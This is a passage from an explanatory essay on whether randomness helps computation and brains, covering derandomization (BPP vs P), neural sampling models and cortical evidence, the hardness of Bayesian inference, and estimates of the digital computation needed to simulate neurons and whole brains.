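De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their theorem does not cover speed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already suggested that a random element might help a machine that learns. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program could try 51, then 52, and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works.

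Random guessing is slower than systematic search in this example. The number must be a square, so the candidates are 64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196. Only 81 works, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try. Random guessing among the 149 numbers takes 149 tries on average, because it can repeat numbers, and has a 19% chance of finding 81 within 31 tries. A program that tries only the squares in order finds it on the second try.

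Turing knew that random guessing can repeat failed tries, but thought this mattered little when there are several solutions. Guessing is faster when solutions are common but the systematic search starts in a long stretch without any. For example, if the solutions are all the numbers from 500,001 to 1,000,000, counting up from 1 takes 500,001 tries, while guessing between 1 and 1,000,000 takes two on average. Guessing also doesn't require remembering which tries failed. Turing therefore preferred it for learning, where he expected many satisfactory behaviours, and pointed out that evolution searches in a similar way.

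Digital computers can use randomness in these ways too. Turing described one with an instruction to throw a die. He noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an instruction, because a program could use the digits of π instead.

### Can a program always replace its coins?

Complexity theorists ask the general version of this question by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and BPP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without randomness. BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) contains those that a coin-flipping program can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. The one-in-three figure is unimportant, because taking the majority answer from 101 runs reduces the chance of error to less than one in a thousand.

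Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a program can ignore its random bits. The conjecture BPP = P is that the reverse is also true. A standard test case is polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether two algebraic expressions are always equal. Multiplying them out may produce an astronomical number of terms. A program can instead substitute random numbers and compare the results. If the expressions have degree at most 20 and the program picks each number from 1 to 2,000, two different expressions agree by accident at most 1% of the time. Nobody has found a fast method without randomness that works for all such expressions.

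Chen and Tell (2023), in *New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture*, describe the main argument for the conjecture, called hardness versus randomness. It relies on a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no fast program can tell from real coin flips. Suppose a program uses 1,000 flips. Trying every possible series of flips would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs. If a generator can stretch 20-bit seeds into suitable 1,000-bit strings, trying every seed takes about a million runs, and the majority answer is correct without any random flips.

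Such a generator can get its apparent randomness from a function that is very hard to compute. Anyone who could tell the generator's output from real coin flips could turn their test into a small circuit that computes the function, so no such test exists if the function has no small circuit. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that good enough generators exist if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Most theorists find this assumption plausible, but nobody has proved it.

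Many individual problems have already lost their coins. Chen and Tell mention testing whether a number is prime and finding out whether two points in a network are connected using very little memory. Two further results came in late 2026:

- For memory rather than time, OpenAI proved the corresponding conjecture, L = BPL. It says that programs whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can solve the same problems with coins as without. According to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the company later released a Lean proof, one that a computer has checked.
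- In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm without randomness for finding the cheapest set of links that joins up a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Only a randomised method had achieved this before, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports.

BPP = P remains open. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), noted that it was missing from the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, while the 1997 theorem needs lower bounds for circuits that operate on bits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), also from November, still assumes that a fast deterministic identity test exists.

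Randomness would still be useful after such a proof. According to Chen and Tell, the standard way of replacing it multiplies the running time of a T-step program by about T, so a million steps become a trillion, although stronger assumptions reduce the slowdown. A program also needs randomness if its input is too large to read in full, as with an opinion poll, or if it faces an opponent who knows its method. A moth that flies erratically when a bat is close may benefit for the second reason, but a robot could do the same with a noisy resistor as its source of randomness.

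### From noisy synapses to samples

Sampling needs randomness that varies with the input in the right way, and synapses could provide it. Their noise makes a neuron's probability of firing rise smoothly with its input instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose 100 synapses receive a spike at once and each has a 30% chance of releasing a packet of transmitter. The neuron receives 30 packets on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If it needs 32 to fire, it fires about 37% of the time. If the chance of release rises to 35%, it fires about 77% of the time.

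Brains can also average noise away. Communications of the ACM's *Brains and Bytes* describes work by Hsi-Ping Wang and colleagues, who combined recordings from cat visual cortex with a simulated neuron. The neuron fired most reliably when about 30 inputs arrived almost together. Fewer than 20 made it less reliable, and more than 40 brought no improvement. Wang's explanation is that extra reliability uses more resources and slightly random results are good enough. If so, the noise would be a by-product of saving resources rather than something that helps the brain compute.

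Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, showed how randomness could be useful for computation. In their model, each neuron stands for a yes-or-no statement and counts as "on" for a fixed period, say 20 milliseconds, after each spike. The network's connections encode a probability distribution over the statements, and the proportion of time the network spends in each on-off pattern equals that pattern's probability.

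Two neurons are enough to see how it works. A hedge has just rustled. Neuron A stands for "the cat is there" and neuron B for "the wind is blowing". Suppose the four possibilities have these probabilities, given the rustle:

| A (cat) | B (wind) | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | 12.5% |
| on | off | 2 | 25% |
| off | on | 4 | 50% |
| on | on | 1 | 12.5% |

Each neuron's voltage u must equal the logarithm of the odds that its statement is true, given what the other neuron is doing. Writing z for a neuron's state, 1 if on and 0 if off, the voltages are

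u_A = 0.69 − 2.08 z_B,  u_B = 1.39 − 2.08 z_A.

The constants 0.69 and 1.39 are the natural logarithms of 2 and 4. The connection between the two neurons is −2.08, the natural logarithm of 1/8. It is negative, so each neuron inhibits the other, because either the cat or the wind is enough to explain the rustle.

While a neuron is off, it fires at random at a rate of eᵘ/20 per millisecond. The network then runs as follows:

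1. Both neurons start off. A has odds of 2, so it would wait 10 milliseconds on average before firing. B has odds of 4 and would wait 5 milliseconds, so B probably fires first.
2. B is now on for 20 milliseconds and inhibits A. The odds for A fall to 1/4, and its average wait rises to 80 milliseconds.
3. B's period ends. If A has stayed silent, both neurons are off again and the race restarts. If A has fired in the meantime, it inhibits B, whose average wait is now 40 milliseconds.

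If B stayed off, A would alternate between 10 milliseconds of waiting and 20 of being on, so it would be on two-thirds of the time, which matches the required odds of 2 to 1. If B stayed on, A would be on for 20 milliseconds in every 100, or 20% of the time. Buesing and colleagues proved that the combined pattern is also correct when both neurons keep changing, and for networks of any size. Over a long run, A is on 37.5% of the time, which is the probability that the cat is there. If the animal then sees branches bending everywhere, an input can hold B on, and A's share falls to 20%, the probability of the cat given that there is wind.

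The model makes strong assumptions. The connection from A to B must be as strong as the one from B to A, which isn't guaranteed in real synapses, and the voltage change from a spike must last exactly as long as the "on" period. The model also puts the randomness in the wrong place, because its neurons fire at random even when their voltage is fixed. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into cortical neurons and found that spikes recurred at the same times to within a millisecond. Most of the randomness would therefore have to come from the synapses or the rest of the network.

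Samples also take time. If the network produces an independent sample every 40 milliseconds, an animal that must act within 200 milliseconds gets five, and its estimate of 37.5% will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. Getting the error down to 5 points takes about 100 samples, or four seconds. Brains could run many copies of the network in parallel, or use only a few samples, as some psychologists believe people do. A laptop can run the same network with pseudorandom numbers, and engineers have built chips that sample using their own noise.

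### What recordings from cortex show

If the visual cortex samples, its activity patterns should occur about as often in darkness as they do, on average, during natural scenes. In darkness it has no evidence, so it should draw samples from its initial expectations. For any observer with an accurate model of its world, those expectations equal its conclusions averaged over typical evidence. In the hedge example, the probability that the cat is there is 31% on the 260 evenings with a rustle and 2.7% on the other 740. The average over all 1,000 evenings is 10%, the same as the probability before anybody listened.

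Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model of the Environment*, tested this in 16 awake ferrets between about one month old, when their eyes open, and about five months old. They recorded from primary visual cortex with 16 electrodes while the animals sat in darkness or watched natural films, moving stripes or random noise. In each 2-millisecond window, they noted which electrodes had picked up a spike, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. With age, the pattern frequencies in darkness became more similar to those during the films. The match was specific to natural scenes, as the theory predicts for an animal that has learned what its surroundings look like.

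But two conditions can have matching firing patterns just because their overall activity rises and falls in the same way. In *Population Rate Dynamics and Multineuron Firing Patterns in Sensory Cortex*, Okun, Yger and colleagues (2012) analysed the same kind of patterns in anaesthetised rats and cats. Changes in the overall firing rate, with many neurons becoming active or silent together, accounted for most of the pattern frequencies. Simulated networks with fixed random connections, which had learned nothing, behaved similarly. This weakens the ferret evidence considerably, although it doesn't by itself explain why natural scenes gave the best match.

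The sampling theory also predicts how much neurons' activity should vary. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, proposed that a neuron's voltage at each moment is a sample of how strongly some visual feature, such as an edge, is present. A clear image leaves less uncertainty, so the samples should vary less. Suppose a feature's strength has variance 1 before the animal looks, and the image provides that strength multiplied by the contrast c, plus noise of variance 1. Bayesian inference then leaves a variance of 1/(1 + c²), which is 1 for a blank screen, 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.1 at c = 3. The average estimate rises from zero to 50% and then 90% of the true strength.

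Recordings show this combination, with voltage rising on average and fluctuating less as contrast increases. Orbán and colleagues compared a fuller model with published recordings and their own new analyses, and found that it also reproduced the correlations between neurons' fluctuations. In *Stimulus Onset Quenches Neural Variability*, Churchland, Yu and colleagues (2010) found the drop in variability in all 14 datasets they examined, from seven areas of cortex in monkeys and cats.

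However, this drop in variability is weaker evidence for sampling because it is so widespread, and a stimulus can steady a network for mechanical reasons. Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, reproduced the main patterns with a circuit that doesn't have to represent any probabilities, in which a stronger input strengthens the feedback that damps fluctuations.

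In a rival account, the number of spikes represents uncertainty, rather than their variation over time. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Bayesian Inference with Probabilistic Population Codes*, consider a population of neurons that each respond most strongly to their own preferred value of some quantity, such as the direction of a sound. Because spike counts vary randomly around an average, a single burst of activity specifies a probability distribution over that quantity. If each neuron responds to directions within about 20 degrees of its favourite, N spikes locate the sound with a standard deviation of about 20/√N degrees, which is 4 degrees for 25 spikes and 2 degrees for 100.

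This makes evidence easy to combine. Suppose hearing provides 25 spikes and vision 100. Adding the two populations' activity gives 125 spikes and a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees, exactly the result of Bayesian inference for two independent clues of that quality. The network does not need to generate noise or wait for samples. But simple sums are not enough for problems like the hedge, where two causes compete, and representing a complicated distribution over many variables can take a huge number of neurons.

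Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Basis of Probabilistic Computation in Visual Cortex*, found that uncertainty decoded from the visual cortex of macaques helped predict the animals' decisions from trial to trial, even when the image was equally clear. The activity therefore contains usable information about uncertainty, but either a sampling code or a probabilistic population code could supply it. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic Population Code Based on Neural Samples*, showed that the same activity can be both samples of image features and a population code for the image's orientation. The disagreement may therefore depend on which quantity an experimenter has in mind. A stronger test would change an animal's uncertainty without changing contrast or overall activity, then check whether neural variability changes too.

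### Noise and voltages do not make inference easy

Even if the cortex samples, it can't do Bayesian inference quickly on every problem. The two-neuron hedge example is tiny, but 100 yes-or-no statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to list. Researchers instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each statement to the ones that directly affect it, with a small table of probabilities for each statement.

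*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (Gregory Cooper, 1990) proves that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

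The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Cooper's kind of network can represent the formula with a fair coin for each variable, a statement for each clause that is true if the coins satisfy that clause, and a final statement that is true if every clause is satisfied. The final statement has a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so anyone who could compute that probability quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

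Suppose a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution. The final statement then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a device that generates random cases would produce one where it is true about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 1,000 attempts per second, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Ordinary problems can run into the same difficulty. The method of imagining evenings and keeping those with a rustle keeps 26% of them. With 20 unrelated clues, each as common as the rustle, it would keep about one in 500 billion.

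Approximation does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993, in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*, that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given evidence with any guaranteed error below one half. An estimator with such a guarantee could be used on Cooper's network to find a solution whenever one exists. The procedure takes as evidence that the final statement is true, estimates the probability that the first variable is true, and rounds the estimate to true or false. If every solution makes the variable true, the exact probability is 1 and the estimate is above one half, so rounding gives the right value. The same holds if every solution makes it false. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value works. The procedure then fixes the variable at that value, repeats these steps for the next one, and checks the result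 at the end.

On some problems, a sampling network like that of Buesing and colleagues takes an enormous time to reach representative patterns. If a noisy device solved every case of Bayesian inference in polynomial time, NP would be contained in BPP, which theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP. Analog machines governed by polynomial equations have the same limit. When their time is measured by path length, they can solve in polynomial time only what ordinary programs can. If such a machine did all Bayesian inference along a path of polynomial length, P would equal NP.

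These theorems concern the hardest cases. Inference is quick when the network's connections are close to a tree, with few loops, and people may mostly face problems like that or accept answers with no guarantee. A digital machine can also use that structure or accept such answers. Noise therefore cannot explain in general why the brain is good at inference, and any claim that it helps needs to specify for which problems.

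### A hypothesis that failed in October 2026

Some results went further than NP-hardness by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. One such result concerns treewidth, which measures how far a network's connections are from forming a tree. Inference algorithms already existed that run in time proportional to the network's size as long as its treewidth stays below a fixed limit. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proved that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can do inference on arbitrary networks in polynomial time once treewidth grows without limit, so bounded treewidth would be necessary for fast inference as well as sufficient.

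OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon after. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is dominated by a factor of 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √(log n), and the algorithm counts solutions as well as deciding whether any exist. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so ETH is false. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the unknown constant, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷. So the algorithm doesn't make inference practical for brains or laptops.

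It does mean that the 2010 proof no longer establishes the treewidth result. Fast inference may still need limited treewidth, but this is no longer settled.

A weaker assumption can replace ETH in many cases. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, and the new algorithm is consistent with it. They prove that this kind of limit carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT formulas can be translated without growing much. Cooper's network is about as large as its formula, so under this hypothesis exact inference on N statements also needs more than 2^(N^c) steps in the worst case, for any fixed c below 1. Their theorem does not directly restore the treewidth result, which has a different form because the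 exponent on the network's size grows with the treewidth.

The refutation also affects the evidence about coins. *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds* (Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, 2023) showed that if a version of ETH for randomised algorithms holds, programs without coins can replace programs with coins on typical inputs, in almost polynomial time. That version is now known to be false. But the proof needs only a much weaker assumption about a harder problem, deciding formulas that mix "for every" and "there exists", and the new algorithm does not refute that assumption.

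Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's depend on P ≠ NP, not on ETH. P ≠ NP remains unproved, but in late November Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96%, up from 95% after the refutation.

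## Estimating the digital computation needed to reproduce neurons and brains

If a digital machine can reproduce the brain despite its continuous voltages and random synapses, the next question is how much computation it would need. Estimates for a human brain range from about 10¹³ operations per second, which an ordinary graphics card can perform, to more than 10²⁰. The estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about how closely a copy must follow each neuron.

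### Copying the statistics instead of the exact answer

In 1950 Turing answered the argument from continuity, which holds that a machine with discrete states could never mimic the nervous system because a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the neuron's output. Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but neither is a differential analyser, which is an analog computer. A digital computer can't predict exactly what an analyser will print when asked for the value of π, but it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Anyone who sees only the answers would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

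Turing's five answers average 3.1406, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The imitation therefore needs only three digits and a source of random numbers. Printing fifteen correct digits of π would make the imitation worse, because no analyser is that accurate.

Similarly, a copy of a neuron needs to match the original only as closely as the original's responses to the same input match each other. The neuron with 100 unreliable synapses receives 30 packets of transmitter on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If a simulation adds a random error of half a packet, the standard deviation rises by only 0.6%. An error of half a packet in the same direction every time matters more because it raises the chance of firing from 37% to 41%. Even then, an experimenter would need to repeat the same input about 2,000 times in both the neuron and the copy to have a good chance of detecting the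 difference. Noise therefore masks small random errors better than small consistent ones, and it makes digits far below the noise level irrelevant, as the noise theorems also imply.

Some neuron models now try to match the statistics of real neurons directly. A neuron near its threshold that receives the same current twice may fire one time and not the other. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a network that turns random numbers into voltage traces, with a spread that depends on the input current. The network reproduces both outcomes at the same current and was checked against recordings from human cortex. An earlier model, NOBLE, suppresses spikes near the threshold, so its neuron seems to need more current than the real one does. This consistent error would affect every neuron in a large simulation.

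Chaos adds a complication because tiny differences in a chaotic system's state grow exponentially. In Turing's example, moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre decides whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Suppose the gap between two simulations of a brain circuit doubles every 20 milliseconds. A difference of one part in a million then reaches full size in 0.4 seconds, and three extra decimal digits of precision delay this by only 0.2 seconds.

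But the circuit itself would diverge just as fast if we could restart it from an identical state, because its synapses would release different packets and its spikes would soon come at different times. Weather is also chaotic, yet climate models get average rainfall roughly right. Chaos does prevent anyone from scanning a brain and predicting what that person will say next week, but a second biological copy would predict it no better than a digital one. Consistent errors in a model's parameters still matter, because they can push a simulated network from normal activity into something like a seizure.

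### How big a network matches one neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021) investigates how complicated a neuron's behaviour is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one. The simulated neuron is a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron deep in the cortex. The simulation divides the cell's branches into small compartments with 12 kinds of ion channel. The researchers fed it random input spikes, and the networks had to predict its voltage and output spikes millisecond by millisecond.

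The researchers began with a much simpler target, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up inputs that leak away and fires when their sum reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched it, but matching the pyramidal cell took seven layers with 128 channels each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University brain centre where the researchers work, puts this at 600 to 900 ordinary artificial units.

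Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These channels pass current only when transmitter arrives and the local voltage is already raised, so active synapses on the same stretch of branch boost one another, and the effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted it equally well. Four hidden units were enough to fit a single branch with nine NMDA synapses. The difficulty therefore seems to come from combining many branches that each do something fairly simple.

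Beniaguev and colleagues described their deep network of several hundred units as only an upper bound on what is needed to reproduce one neuron, because a smaller network might exist that their training had not found. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller model that reaches the same accuracy with 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network. A version that first adds up neighbouring synapses on each branch needs 8,104. The new model is smaller mainly because it has a memory, made up of about 20 quantities that decay at different rates, much as voltages and ion concentrations do in a cell. The original network instead recalculates the neuron's condition from a window of past inputs each time.

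Both papers measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as likelier to contain one than a random millisecond without. Both networks score about 0.991 out of 1, but this standard is looser than it may seem because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second and a model wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the other milliseconds, it produces two false spikes for every real one. Nobody knows how much that would matter in a network of billions of neurons. Both networks were also imitating a simulated neuron, with random inputs and synapses that never learned, so neither result directly measures a living cell.

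Some human neurons produce calcium spikes in their dendrites that shrink as the input gets stronger, which the ordinary artificial unit can't do. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) describes these spikes in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. The spikes are largest when the injected current only just reaches the threshold, and they shrink at stronger currents with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. At twice the threshold, a spike therefore falls to e^(−1/0.39), or about 8% of its full size.

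This allows a dendrite to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Either input alone produces a full dendritic spike, and the two together produce almost nothing. A unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, both together do too. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR in a computer model with two groups of 25 synapses. They stimulated the living cells with an electrode rather than through synapses, and in 20 of 37 cells the dendritic spikes never triggered a spike at the cell body.

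A program can reproduce the dendrite's XOR response in a handful of operations, by adding the two currents, comparing the sum with the threshold and evaluating one exponential. XOR requires more than one layer only when the units have a simple threshold. Dendrites are evidence that the integrate-and-fire neuron is too simple for some purposes, but not that a better model has to be large.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

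The simplest estimate for a brain charges for each spike that arrives at a synapse:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per neuron per second × operations per arriving spike.

Multiplying roughly 800 trillion synapses by one spike a second and one operation per spike arriving at a synapse gives 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The synapse count is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

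Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and by 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. One operation is enough to add a synapse's strength to a running total, while 100 allows for synapses that weaken with use or learn. After comparing this estimate with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary.

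In that formula, the operations per arriving spike matter most, since they vary by a factor of 100 and the other two terms by a factor of 10 each. The choice of neuron model can matter far more. The Rulkov model, a two-variable rule that produces realistic spiking patterns, needs only 8 operations per step, according to the survey *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026). In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, using models that treat the cell as a single point or divide it into five compartments.

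The table applies each model to a human cortex of 20 billion neurons. It assumes one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond for the trained networks, and one step per millisecond for the Rulkov model.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rulkov model, synapses not included (*Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*) | 8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
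| Point or five-compartment neuron (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 300–4,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Leaky memory neuron, 8,104 parameters (Spieler and colleagues) | 16,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Leaky memory neuron, 53,000 parameters (Spieler and colleagues) | 106,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer network, 10 million parameters (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 20 million | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The models in the last three rows imitate the same simulated cell to about the same accuracy, yet the computation they need differs by a factor of more than 1,000. An estimate for the whole brain based on the 2020 network would therefore have been at least that many times too high. Large estimates based on the complexity of neurons are weak evidence that reproducing a brain takes a lot of computation, because they also depend on how good the modeller is at finding a compact description. Small estimates, on the other hand,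 may leave out something that matters.

Leading AI chips perform at least 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 6 to 80 of them could supply the raw arithmetic for the cortex in the second row. Memory is a tighter limit. Turing cited guesses of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain's storage and favoured the low end. At 5 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes, near the top of that range. A simulator needs more memory than this because it must also record which neurons each synapse connects.

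Simulating a brain in real time is much harder than the number of operations suggests, because it also takes a lot of memory and fast communication between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, so a whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can perform the roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second that a mouse brain requires, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same memory per neuron, a human cortex needs 300 to 600 terabytes, or about 1,000 to 2,000 chips, which must also exchange spikes quickly enough to keep up with the brain.

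### What brain simulations reproduce so far

These estimates assume that somebody knows what to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches an animal's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The fruit fly is the best test of the difference, because researchers have mapped nearly all the neurons and synapses in its nervous system, producing what is called a connectome. The 2024 map of the female brain covers 139,255 neurons. The 2026 map of the male, which includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, covers about 166,700 (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*).

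A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons but not their strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Shiu and colleagues filled in these missing values in 2024. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, made negative if the connection was inhibitory, times a single constant tuned by trial and error. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that whole-brain fly models have predicted neural responses and circuit functions in feeding and grooming.

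A connectome-based model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons in the larval zebrafish was even simpler, with neurons that respond in direct proportion to their inputs. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. In circuits like these, wiring seems to matter more than the details of each cell. This may not hold for mammals because, as Mineault points out, learning shapes much more of what their cortex does.

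Other groups have added a body to the simulation. At the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a digital fly whose 96 leg muscles connect to the matching motor neurons in the nerve cord map, along with thousands of sensory bristles and receptors. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a cue to walk left or right activated a group of neurons descending from the brain, and their activity resembled recordings from live flies. Activating those neurons in the model made the digital fly turn.

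Realistic walking alone would be weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network was flexible enough to make up for the wrong brain. Many of the viral demonstrations that followed the male connectome's release have the same problem. According to Mineault, the programmer who made a fly brain play the video game Beat Saber has said that it is overtrained on one track and doesn't generalise to others.

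At larger scales, computers can simulate networks bigger than any that researchers have mapped in detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its neurons are biophysically detailed, but modellers must infer most of a mouse's wiring with algorithms, since the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre. In a test of the German supercomputer JUPITER's capacity, a team showed that a spiking network could scale to the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of a human cortex, Futurism reports. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the largest human sample with synapse-level detail.

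Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Most also limit or omit learning and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Whether these omissions matter is an open question in every species, including the worm.

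### Can a copy leave out the fine detail?

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who describe the brain as a hybrid of continuous and discrete processes, argued in December 2025 that its levels cannot be separated. A programmer can ignore a laptop's transistors because the chip's designers made sure that small variations in them never affect the program. Nobody designed the brain this way. Ion channels affect dendrites, dendrites affect circuits, and circuit activity and energy supply change the ion channels in turn. So, in their view, there is no clean level at which one can extract the brain's program and discard the rest. Their main concern was consciousness, but if they are right, the table's lower estimates of the computation needed are also in doubt.

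A system whose levels influence each other can still be summarized. In the detailed pyramidal cell simulation, the channels change the voltage and the voltage opens and closes the channels, yet about 20 decaying quantities captured the cell's spiking well. Those who think the levels are inseparable can reasonably object that the simulation left out all slow processes, such as changes in the number of channels over hours, and that a summary fitted under one set of conditions may fail under another. No result for a single cell with fixed properties can answer this objection.

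Simulating fine detail would also take less computation if much of that detail changes slowly. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs 100 chemical quantities, and each quantity takes 10 operations to update, then updating them all every millisecond takes 10²⁰ operations a second. If the quantities change over minutes, one update a second is enough, which takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Inseparable levels would therefore make a digital copy larger, perhaps impractically so for some time, but not impossible in principle.

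Romain Brette objects that neural dynamics are not an algorithm. An algorithm is an ordered sequence of steps that gives the same answer however long each step takes. In a brain, billions of voltages change at once and continuously affect one another, so timing is part of the process. This is a fair criticism of describing neurons as if they execute a program. But a digital machine can reproduce processes that are not algorithms, such as charge leaking from a capacitor, which Euler's method can approximate to any desired accuracy.

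Brette's point does affect whether engineers can hope to reduce the computation needed. If the brain carried out a compact algorithm, they could run it without simulating neurons, perhaps with far fewer than 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it doesn't, a faithful copy has to simulate the brain's dynamics, and do so in real time if it controls a body. Machines could still perform the same tasks by other means, but they would be evidence about the tasks and not about how the brain does them.

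To test whether a copy of a circuit needs a finer variable, such as the state of the NMDA receptors or the amount of dopamine, researchers can predict the circuit's next spikes from its past spikes alone, then again with that variable included. If the second prediction is no better, the copy can leave the variable out. Repeating identical trials shows how much added detail could improve the prediction. If a neuron's input varies by 4.6 packets between identical trials and a model's typical error is 4.7, all the missing detail accounts for an error of only about one packet, because errors from independent sources add as squares and the square root of 4.7² − 4.6² is about 1.

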